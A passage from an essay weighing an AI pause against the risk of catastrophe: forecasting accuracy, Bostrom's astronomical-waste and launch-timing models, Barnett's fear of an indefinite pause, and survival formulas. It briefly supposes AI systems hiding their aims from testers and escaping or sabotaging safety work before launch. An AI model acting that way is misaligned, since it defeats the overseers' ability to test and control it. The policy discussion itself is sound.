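The origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for it is the believer's judgement. Alexander never showed how he arrived at 50%, so anyone who adopts his figure is trusting his judgement. If there is reason to think hope or fear has distorted that judgement, the figure deserves less weight. The same suspicion about Barnett would not weaken his claims about the price of computing, because anyone can check them.

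People who want to stop AI also have a motive to believe that stopping would require little sacrifice. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's study pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right about the danger, they are among the most important people in history, which is a pleasant thing to believe. Motives may influence what both sides believe, in which case they give no reason to favour either forecast.

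### Forecasts over 25 years

Heninger writes that if people decide not to build AGI, the future seems "much less uncertain". There is only a little evidence on whether anyone can see decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked predictions made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters gave the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change or regions break away. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes to about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

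The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For each forecast, they squared the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists scored an average of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. Someone who knew the overall rate of change in advance and gave that figure every time would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise didn't help, though both groups did better than the roughly 0.13 that giving the overall rate would have scored. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

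These results are evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead. Predicting a muddled future mostly means predicting slow-moving things, such as which governments survive and how rich countries are, so the results give Heninger some support for the first few decades of a stop. But Tetlock and colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists in nuclear weapons, and only 11 of the 34 in 1997. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to enter many small risks as zero. The researchers also say they asked fairly easy questions in a calm period of history.

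The forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period got longer, a mistake that matters for any long forecast. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 19% chance of happening within ten years and a 41% chance within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower figures than these for the later dates. Someone who judges the next few years safe and extends that feeling to a century will probably underestimate the danger in the same way.

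In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists gave 11% by 2022 and the others 18%. No one used them, so the specialists scored better. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between those two estimates. People who predict that a disaster won't happen usually have the better record until one does. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have had the worse scores if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

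The same would be true after a stop. If Alexander is right that a world without AI has a 50% chance of ruin within a century, and the risk is the same every year, that world would still have an 84% chance of getting through the first 25 years. If the risk over the century were only 7%, that chance would be 98%. Twenty-five quiet years would therefore be almost as likely on Alexander's view as on Heninger's, and people living through them would learn very little about which view was right.

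## Whether never building advanced AI would itself be a catastrophe

Even if Heninger is right that a world without advanced AI would stay free and flawed and slowly grow richer, some philosophers would still call that future a catastrophe if it lasted forever, because of all the good that would never happen.

Bostrom is the best known of them, though he has also done much to spread the fear of AI. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, a British opinion website, he said it would be "tragic" if people never developed advanced AI, because he thinks a really great future requires superintelligence. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody can say anything good about it and a ban becomes permanent. He thought this unlikely, and he still wanted people to worry slightly more about AI than they did.

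### The argument from lost potential

The argument has four steps:

1. Humanity could have a vast future.
2. Most of that future depends on advanced AI.
3. A permanent stop would therefore forfeit most of it.
4. By Ord's definition, the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how much human life the future could hold. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for the next billion years, there would be about 10^16 human lives. If people settled space, they could live at least 10^34 years in total, or about 10^32 lives of a century each. If most minds ran on computers, the total could reach 10^54 years of experience. Even without counting computer minds, a humanity that flourished on Earth for a billion years would realise only one part in 10^16 of its potential, which by this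 measure is hardly better than dying out next year.

Bostrom counts *permanent stagnation*, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. Technological maturity means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Stagnation might be permanent because civilisation collapses and never recovers, collapses and recovers repeatedly, or settles on a plateau. A muddled future that lasted for ever would be a plateau, and Bostrom mentions a stable world regime that blocks new technology as one possible cause. He includes the ability to build superintelligent minds in technological maturity, so a world that could never build them would be stagnant by his definition.

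Bostrom defines stagnation by how far technology advances, and he says it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad. One could even be welcome if it prevented a worse one. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could therefore agree that a permanent stop is an existential catastrophe and still choose it.

Ord's definition also leaves room to doubt the fourth step, because the definition concerns the destruction of potential. A society that keeps its universities, factories and freedom to lift the ban still has its potential, even if it never uses it. A world regime that nobody could overthrow would destroy that potential, but a ban that each generation freely renewed might not, even though the outcome would be the same.

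### Whether AI is necessary or only faster

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, argue that a vast future needs AI for several reasons. Some research might take people thousands of years without it. Protection against engineered germs, asteroids and ecological collapse may require better prediction and coordination than people can manage. Settling other stars would require machines that can act on their own, since a radio signal from Earth takes more than four years to reach even the nearest of those stars.

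Doing research faster with AI would hardly matter over a billion years. If people needed 100,000 years for work that AI could do in a century, the delay would take up about 0.01% of the billion years. AI is necessary only if people could never do the work themselves or would not survive long enough to finish it.

The argument that advanced AI would protect humanity from other dangers is stronger, but it applies to some dangers more than others. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, without any help from advanced AI. For dangers from new technology, Bostrom told UnHerd that the order of development matters. If people develop advanced synthetic biology first, then molecular nanotechnology and then AI, they have to survive three dangers in turn. If AI comes first and goes well, he expects it to handle the other two. If each danger carried a 10% chance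 of extinction, humanity would have a 73% chance of surviving in the first order and 90% in the second.

This assumes that AI would be just as dangerous after a delay. If the risk from AI were 30% now but only 5% later, waiting would give a 77% chance of survival, compared with 70% for building AI first. Bostrom acknowledges that the choice is more complicated than his example, because people need time to prepare for AI.

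How much space settlement depends on AI varies with who does the settling. The 10^54 figure assumes minds that run on computers, so it requires something close to advanced AI. The 10^34 years of biological life might not, though nobody knows whether people could reach other stars by slower means. AI plausibly makes a vast future much more likely, but nobody has shown that a future without it must stay small.

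### Whether a forgone gain is as bad as a loss

People in a permanently muddled future would miss the chance to settle other galaxies, but they would be no worse off than before, like someone who never buys a winning lottery ticket. On the impersonal view, this makes no difference, because the people who might have lived in those galaxies count as much as anyone. On the person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the only losers are those who might have lived longer with AI's help. Bostrom has since tried to calculate their interests.

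People can care a great deal about human extinction without accepting the cosmic form of the impersonal view. Bostrom quotes a passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation has only just begun. If a muddled future lasted that long, it would preserve everything Parfit feared losing.

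Robert Adams, another philosopher whom Bostrom quotes, bases our duties to the future on a shared human project that includes the search for knowledge, a more just and peaceful society, cultural traditions, and the lives of our grandchildren. Bostrom argues that any existential catastrophe would end this project or drastically limit it. Extinction clearly would, but a permanent muddled future would leave most of what Adams lists intact.

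In January 2024, a writer using the name H.F. asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why people couldn't simply accept the human condition as it was in 2010. H.F. imagined a future in which humans remain the dominant species for more than ten thousand years, nobody builds AGI, and everyone ages and dies within about a century. H.F. argued that the value of life depends on its quality, not its length or the number of people who live, and that minds running on computers would not be human at all. H.F. would also have preferred the certain collapse of civilisation without AGI to a chance of extinction above 5% with it, because people have recovered from collapses before.

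Several readers disagreed. One said that dying is bad, and that people could extend life without AGI, though it would be harder. Another pointed out that quality of life has risen along with population and life expectancy since the Industrial Revolution, so opposing growth in those two might also hold back quality of life.

The same reader asked H.F. to choose between a perfect utopia with one second of mild headache and an empty universe. H.F. chose the empty universe, fearing that serious suffering might appear in the utopia later. After the reader ruled that out, H.F. found the utopia more attractive but still leaned towards the empty universe as the more rational choice. This is an awkward position for someone who wants to stop AI to prevent extinction.

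A more modest defence of H.F.'s future is that someone who values happiness as well as the absence of suffering can still think a long and decent life for humanity on Earth is too good to risk. But that future has to last, and another reader doubted it would, because apparently stable empires in Rome and China had collapsed after a few hundred years. H.F. later added a note saying that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic.

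### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) examined how much is lost by delaying advanced technology on the total utilitarian view, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being. Such technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that some of them never live. Even if all of them were biological humans, he estimated that more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay.

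Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than building quickly, and that reducing it by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up only a tiny part of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk means losing, on average, 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

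In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett objects that this argument depends on four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly compelling:

- Value rises in proportion to resources, so two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one.
- Nothing important is lost if everyone now alive dies and other people carry on.
- The civilisation that eventually spreads through space will be just as valuable after a long delay.
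- A benefit matters equally whenever it happens.

Rejecting the first assumption would make a permanent stop look less terrible. If each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before, a good future on Earth might be worth a sizeable share of a good future in space. The interests of people alive today would also count for more relative to the far future.

Anyone who thinks people have a special claim on us because they already exist will find the second assumption hard to accept. Nearly everyone alive today would die during a century's delay, and on Bostrom's total view this is a minor loss.

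Barnett thinks the third assumption conflicts with the usual case for worrying about AI. If human values are so fragile that an AI could easily fail to share them, humans might also lose them over thousands of years of cultural and biological change. Ten million years is more than thirty times as long as our species has existed, so his objection is good against delays on that scale. It is much weaker against a fifty-year delay, because many of today's children would still be alive at the end of it.

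The result is most sensitive to the fourth assumption. If we care 1% less about a benefit for each year we have to wait for it, a percentage point of safety justifies a delay of only about one year. At 0.1%, it justifies about ten years. These figures assume that success is otherwise almost certain, but they show that even a small discount can cut the justified delay from 10 million years to about ten. Many philosophers think it wrong to care less about people just because they live later, so rejecting the assumption is also open to objection.

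Anyone who accepts all four assumptions should tolerate a very long delay but regard a permanent stop as a disaster. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that authors often use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, although Bostrom's paper was about the loss from expanding late. The two losses are very different, as the table shows for a future that could last a billion years.

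| What happens | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|
| AI arrives 50 years late | 0.000005% |
| AI arrives 1,000 years late | 0.0001% |
| AI arrives 10 million years late | 1% |
| AI never arrives, and a vast future needs it | nearly 100% |
| Humanity dies out now | 100% |

On this view, a permanent stop is almost exactly as bad as extinction. A pause that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points would be worthwhile if it had a 3% chance of becoming permanent, but not if it had a 15% chance. Barnett finds it somewhat paradoxical that longtermists would support a policy with a significant chance of stopping AI permanently.

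### What advocates of a pause want

Many people who want to halt AI agree that it should exist one day. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders thought "humanity never builds AGI" would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), along with Bensinger's reply to the UnHerd interview. Bensinger agreed that society could overreact to AI, but thought underreacting was far more likely and would be far more harmful. In the hopeful futures he can realistically imagine, an over-cautious society takes much too long to build AGI but eventually builds it.

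Bostrom (2026) makes a similar point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading figures at the same institute. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence eventually, and they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition.

Mowshowitz also thinks that never building AGI would be tragic, but far less so than everyone dying. The highest risk of extinction he would accept to avoid giving up AGI for ever is above 2% but far below 50%. A strict total utilitarian who thought a vast future needed AGI would accept almost any risk short of certain extinction, because even a 1% chance of that future would be worth far more than humanity staying on Earth for ever. Mowshowitz's lower limit makes sense only if he sees a good deal of value in an ordinary human future.

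However, these people would not decide when a pause ends. In the 2025 poll, 30% of Americans wanted nobody to ever develop superhuman AI. Barnett warns that people who fear for their jobs, or who like things as they are, could take over a pause meant to be temporary.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% is for an indefinite pause, which by his definition need only delay advanced AI by more than ten years. It is not the chance that AI never arrives. He sees three ways such a pause could happen. Governments could ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a pause meant to be short. Or they could allow AI in theory but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it.

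His example of an extended pause is Germany. By his account, its government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and this became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. The last three closed in April 2023. But the moratorium revived a policy that already had wide support. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the plants' working lives only months before Fukushima.

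Barnett also lists moratoriums that governments soon lifted, including a 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research. It stopped American government funding for some experiments. Scientists wanted to resume the work, and after about three years officials ended the moratorium and adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals individually. If AI were paused, many people would probably want the pause to continue, and a powerful industry would probably want it to end. Barnett gives too few examples to show how often each side wins.

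Barnett expects governments to keep extending a pause on AI because a dangerous system could hide its aims from testers. He doubts that companies could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an incredible breakthrough in understanding what happens inside it.

His argument is persuasive if the law requires strict proof. But regulators approve medicines and aircraft without it because they accept a small remaining risk. One of Barnett's readers suggested that a moratorium could also exempt particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe. Whether a pause can end therefore depends partly on the conditions set for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires both broad scientific agreement and strong public support, so the ban could stay in place if either is missing.

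Barnett adds that a pause may become harder to lift the longer it lasts. If computers keep improving during the pause, companies could use them to make a sudden leap in AI as soon as it ended. A government that foresaw this might prefer to extend the pause, which would make the eventual leap larger. Barnett acknowledges that the government could instead ease the restrictions in small steps, but he thinks doing so very slowly might have much the same effect as an indefinite ban.

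However, falling training costs and the rewards for defecting would tend to end a pause. Mowshowitz complains of whiplash from hearing both that nobody can stop AI and that people might accidentally stop it forever. Barnett can consistently believe that either might happen, but the more he expects cheap training to undermine a ban, the less he should fear a permanent one. Germany's nuclear phase-out didn't face this pressure because nobody can secretly build a reactor at home.

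Bostrom's 2026 paper warns that a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban", but also that signatories could cheat or move the work underground. A pause might also come too early and seem pointless, so that people would refuse another when they needed it.

### How likely "never" is

Mowshowitz puts the chance that people hold AGI back indefinitely between 1% and 10%, assuming that it is not too difficult to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. He doubts that a culture can lock itself into one choice for ever. Bostrom's 2013 paper supports him with the argument that the longer the period, the less likely technology is to stay on a plateau rather than advance to maturity or collapse.

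A million years is about 40,000 generations. A ban would have an even chance of lasting that long only if each generation's chance of abandoning it were below about 1 in 58,000. No human institution has come close to that reliability.

A stop could still become permanent if a disaster destroyed civilisation before anyone lifted it. Barnett describes a version of this, in which people under a stable world regime come to see stagnation as natural, until an outside shock kills everyone centuries later. He does not find it particularly plausible. If each century has a constant chance *r* of such a disaster and a constant chance *s* that people change their minds and end the stop, the chance that the disaster comes first is roughly *r*/(*r* + *s*). For *r*, the table uses Ord's estimate of risk from causes other than AI and the superforecasters' estimate, treating both as risks per century. The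 values of *s* are invented.

| Chance per century that the stop ends | Ruin comes first, at Ord's 6.7% | Ruin comes first, at the superforecasters' 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 1% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 1% | 87% | 38% |

On Ord's figures, even a stop that people are quite likely to lift within a century has about a one in eight chance of becoming permanent. For a longtermist, it therefore matters a great deal whether a treaty includes a workable way to end the stop, such as a safety standard developers could realistically meet.

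## Weighing a stalled field against the risk of catastrophe

Suppose that governments could choose only once, between building advanced AI now and never building it. The comparison depends on four quantities:

- *a*, the *transition risk*, which is the one-off chance that building advanced AI ends in catastrophe
- *d*, the chance that a world without advanced AI ends in disaster anyway
- *M*, the value of a muddled future
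- *V*, the value of a future in which advanced AI succeeds

If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, going ahead is worth (1 − *a*)*V* on average and stopping is worth (1 − *d*)*M*. Going ahead therefore has the higher expected value when

*a* < 1 − (1 − *d*)*M*/*V*

The table shows the highest transition risk at which going ahead is still better. It sets *d* at 7%, which is close to what Ord's estimates imply, and at 50%, which is Alexander's figure.

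| Chance of disaster without AI | Muddled future as good as success with AI | Half as good | A tenth as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 54% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

In the first column, the only reason to build AI is protection from other disasters, so the decision depends only on *d*. In the last column, switching between Ord's and Alexander's estimates changes the threshold by only four percentage points. On either estimate, someone who thinks success with AI would be ten times as good as muddling along should accept a very dangerous gamble. Much of the argument about pandemics and stagnation is therefore about *d*, which matters less than *M*/*V*, and the value of *M*/*V* is mainly a question of ethics.

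People disagree enormously about *M*/*V*. A total utilitarian who thinks a vast future needs AI would put the ratio at almost zero, which makes the threshold almost 100%. H.F., who wanted humanity to stay as it was in 2010, would put the ratio above 1. If a muddled future is worth 1.2 times as much as success with AI and *d* is 7%, the threshold is below zero, so no level of safety would justify going ahead.

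The formula also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence thought an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could keep everyone else in servitude forever. If failure is as bad as success is good, each threshold in the table halves, so 91% becomes about 45%.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The argument in Bostrom's paper is a special case of this formula. He takes the person-affecting view, measuring value by how long people now alive can expect to live and setting aside everyone who might be born later. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette because a player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas we will all die even without AI.

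Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, which would give an average lifespan of about 1,400 years. The 40 years already allow for ordinary dangers, so *d* drops out and the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives. If each year with AI were twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%.

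The 97% threshold depends on giving a year in the thirteenth century of somebody's life as much weight as next year. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The threshold then falls to 44%.

Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's averages also assume nearly everyone gets the treatment, though rich people or rich countries might keep it to themselves. If only one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, most people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. The average would still rise from 40 years to about 54, and the threshold would be 25%.

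Delaying AI could mean that people now alive die before it can save them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In a world of 8.2 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk means about 82 million deaths on average, as many as occur in 16 months. If a successful AI would end nearly all deaths at once, a delay that removed one percentage point of risk would save more lives than it lost only if it lasted less than 16 months. In 2003, Bostrom calculated that, on the total utilitarian view, removing the same percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. In practice, new treatments would take time to test and to reach everyone, so an earlier launch would save fewer lives than the 16-month calculation assumes.

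### Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause

Governments and companies can also wait for safer AI and then build it. In Bostrom's timing models, safety research cuts the transition risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best launch date is the one that gives people now alive the most expected years, or the most valuable ones. These are some of his results:

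| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| People care 3% less for each year of waiting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| The same, and life with AI is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

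Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, because most of AI's benefits lie centuries ahead while the risk of death is immediate. But it can shorten the wait if AI would make life much better, because people would be impatient for the improvement. Risk aversion also matters, because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it. Bostrom uses a moderate level of risk aversion, taken from research on how people value extra years of life.

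Even cautious people in this model accept a lot of risk. In the last row, they launch once the risk has fallen from 50% to 21%, or from 80% to 58%. Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, the risk is soon small, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting is mostly pointless.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects researchers to learn much more once they can study the dangerous system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best plan is to pause after reaching AGI, for about nine months if the starting risk is 20% and about 16 months if it is 50%.

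Bostrom concludes that if developers could also choose when AGI arrived, their best option at either level of risk would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 16 months.

The advice follows almost directly from the assumed burst of safety research, and nobody has measured how large such a burst would be. The advice also assumes that the finished system does no harm while researchers study it. If an AI could escape or sabotage the work before launch, developers would already be taking much of the risk that the pause is meant to reduce.

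Bostrom's model of safety testing supports flexibility more than speed. Developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but they can test it repeatedly. The chance of failing each test equals the system's chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with an 80% chance of catastrophe fails 80% of the time. Developers who act on the results launch safe-looking systems early and hold back suspicious ones. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

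Medical progress without advanced AI would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom says that if people could expect their chance of dying from age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait would be no worse for them than a wait of less than ten years is now. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, even though it would change his results so much. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of AGI might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

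### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including several that Barnett and Belrose also fear. Others are less familiar. A pause that exempted national security would push AI work towards the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Badly written rules could keep companies busy with paperwork without making anything safer. If people called for a pause, did not get one and saw no disaster, others might ignore their next warning. A pause could also cause a recession, after which people might treat politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

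One forum critic answered that most of these are failures to achieve a real pause. That is fair, but a government has to judge the pause it is likely to get, including the chance that it fails. The critic's point about the recession is stronger, since the economy did well enough before today's AI.

Bostrom most favours a pause by the leading company alone, which would need no new police or inspectors and would end when a competitor caught up. But he says the leader is at most a few months ahead, so such a pause might be shorter than the 9 to 16 months in his own scenario. A longer one would need agreement between rivals. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He is warier of a worldwide ban because, if strictly enforced, it would leave nowhere for development to continue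 and so be more likely to become permanent.

Bostrom adds another way a pause could last forever. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades will always suit them. Decades later, their successors will be in the same position. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

### Who bears the risk and who decides

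The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and mostly their well-being. People also have wishes about what happens after they die, and Häggström cares about future generations. He expects that hardly any ordinary people, if asked, would accept a 95% or even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

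Häggström also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble for humanity without its informed consent. He grants that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all.

The comparison with surgery fails on consent. A patient chooses the operation and is the only one who dies if it goes wrong, whereas a few companies and governments would make the choice about AI, and failure would kill those who had refused as well as those who had agreed. On the forum, Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient who makes the final decision may still want somebody to work out the trade-offs. He also doubted that the decision on AI would come from a fully legitimate process, whatever anyone wrote about it. His answer defends working out the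 trade-offs, but it doesn't give the companies a right to act on the result.

People's interests also differ. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more. But giving priority to the sick normally means treating them first, without endangering healthy people.

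Another critic pointed out that the transition risk in Bostrom's simplest formula could also be read as the share of humanity that dies. The formula would then make it acceptable to kill up to 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this horrifying, and gambling with everyone's lives is arguably worse, because it could leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He had shown only that the gamble raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and his later models include more of what matters. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the same number die.

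His answer about children is less convincing. He agrees that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but points out that younger people also love their parents and may want an earlier one for them. He thinks the two preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but it leaves out those not yet born.

A reader rebuilt Bostrom's simplest timing model and let people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launching advanced AI grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, down from 1,120. Even a small concern for future people therefore removes most of the reason to hurry.

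Bostrom says he doesn't hold that only existing people matter. He treats that view as one of several moral theories that share the decision in a "moral parliament", and he examined the interests of future people in earlier papers. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. His main critic on this point agreed that governments care less about future people, but answered that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The critic is right about what most people want. The paper is still useful for showing how much people now alive could lose from a delay, but its waiting times leave out too much to guide policy on their own.

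### How long to wait if survival is all that matters

We can also ask when to launch AI so that humanity is most likely to survive. Suppose that the *background risk*, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, is a constant *h*. Suppose also that research lowers the transition risk at a rate *k* a year, so that after *t* years it has fallen from *a*₀ to

*a* = *a*₀*e*^(−*kt*)

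Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch. If a successful AI removes the background risk, the chance of surviving both is

*S* = *e*^(−*ht*)(1 − *a*)

One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about *ka* and exposes a world that would otherwise have survived the launch to a risk of *h*. The gain from waiting is therefore *ka* and the loss is *h*(1 − *a*). Differentiating *S* gives the same result. It is worth waiting as long as the gain is larger, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal:

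*ka* = *h*(1 − *a*), so *a* = *h*/(*h* + *k*)

The wait until then is (1/*k*) × ln(*a*₀/*a*), or no time at all if the starting risk is already below that level.

With a starting risk of 20%, a *k* of 5% and a background risk of 7% a century (about 0.07% a year), the best moment comes after about 53 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 1.4%. If the background risk is instead 50% a century (about 0.7% a year), the best moment comes after about 10 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 12%. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *k*.

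| Wait before launch | Chance of survival if background risk is 7% a century | If it is 50% a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 87% | 82% |
| 53 years | 95% | 68% |
| 100 years | 93% | 50% |

In both columns, a ten-year wait is better than none. The estimates of background risk matter much more for a fifty-year wait, which raises the chance of survival by 15 points in one column and lowers it by 12 in the other.

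The speed of safety research matters just as much:

| Transition risk falls each year by about | Best wait if background risk is 7% a century | If it is 50% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 years | none |
| 5% | 53 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 33 years | 11 years |

Bostrom's simplest timing model uses almost the same rule, but replaces *h* with each person's annual chance of dying. He sets this at 2.5%, about 35 times the lower background risk in the tables. This higher risk is why counting only people now alive shortens the wait so much.

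However, an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. It gives the right average lifespan, but only if people die at the same rate every year from the start, whereas most will die in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, which would rise to roughly 0.9% within a decade as today's population ages. With these rates, his model gives a best wait of nine or ten years, rather than eight months, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. So even someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably favour a pause of several years.

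### Whether safety research would advance during a stop

All these waits are based on the assumption that the transition risk keeps falling while AI development is stopped. That could happen, since existing systems would stay in use and researchers could keep studying them. They might learn to understand how a model works internally, or find better ways to test whether it is deceiving them, which companies have little time to do when they are racing each other.

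But a long stop would also remove some of what makes safety research productive. Heninger expects money and talent to leave AI when it stalls, and some of those leaving would be safety researchers. The draft treaty of 2025 would forbid work that brings superintelligence closer, which includes some safety research. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn fastest from the dangerous system itself, they would run out of easy discoveries well before the stop ended. Progress might fall from 10% a year at first to 1% a year after two decades. It would then make sense to wait through the productive years, but to extend the stop beyond them only if the background risk was very low.

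The transition risk could rise during a stop. If growing computing power led to the sudden leap that Barnett fears, safety methods developed on old systems might not work on the new ones. A stop is therefore most useful if governments pay for safety research while it lasts and limit the growth of computing power.

### What other models count as the cost of delay

In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of the same trade-off between background risk and transition risk. In it, a government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If safety improves by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the transition risk is about 1%. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at about 9%. A new safety method that cut the transition risk from 15% to 8% could therefore make things worse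 by persuading that government to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

Charles Jones, the economist who modelled a shrinking population, treats delay as slower growth. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper in which Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer.

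Suppose AI raises income by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Suppose also that people at first value a year of life at six times their yearly income. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until they value a year of life at ten times their income, when the expected loss from the risk equals the gain in income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a risk of about 4%. People who are already rich therefore have only a weak reason to risk extinction for ordinary growth. Longer life is a stronger reason, and Jones finds that people should accept far more risk if AI also reduces deaths.

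Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could improve the chance of surviving this period by shortening it, even if it temporarily raised the danger. In later work with the economist Philip Trammell, he distinguished risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each advance.

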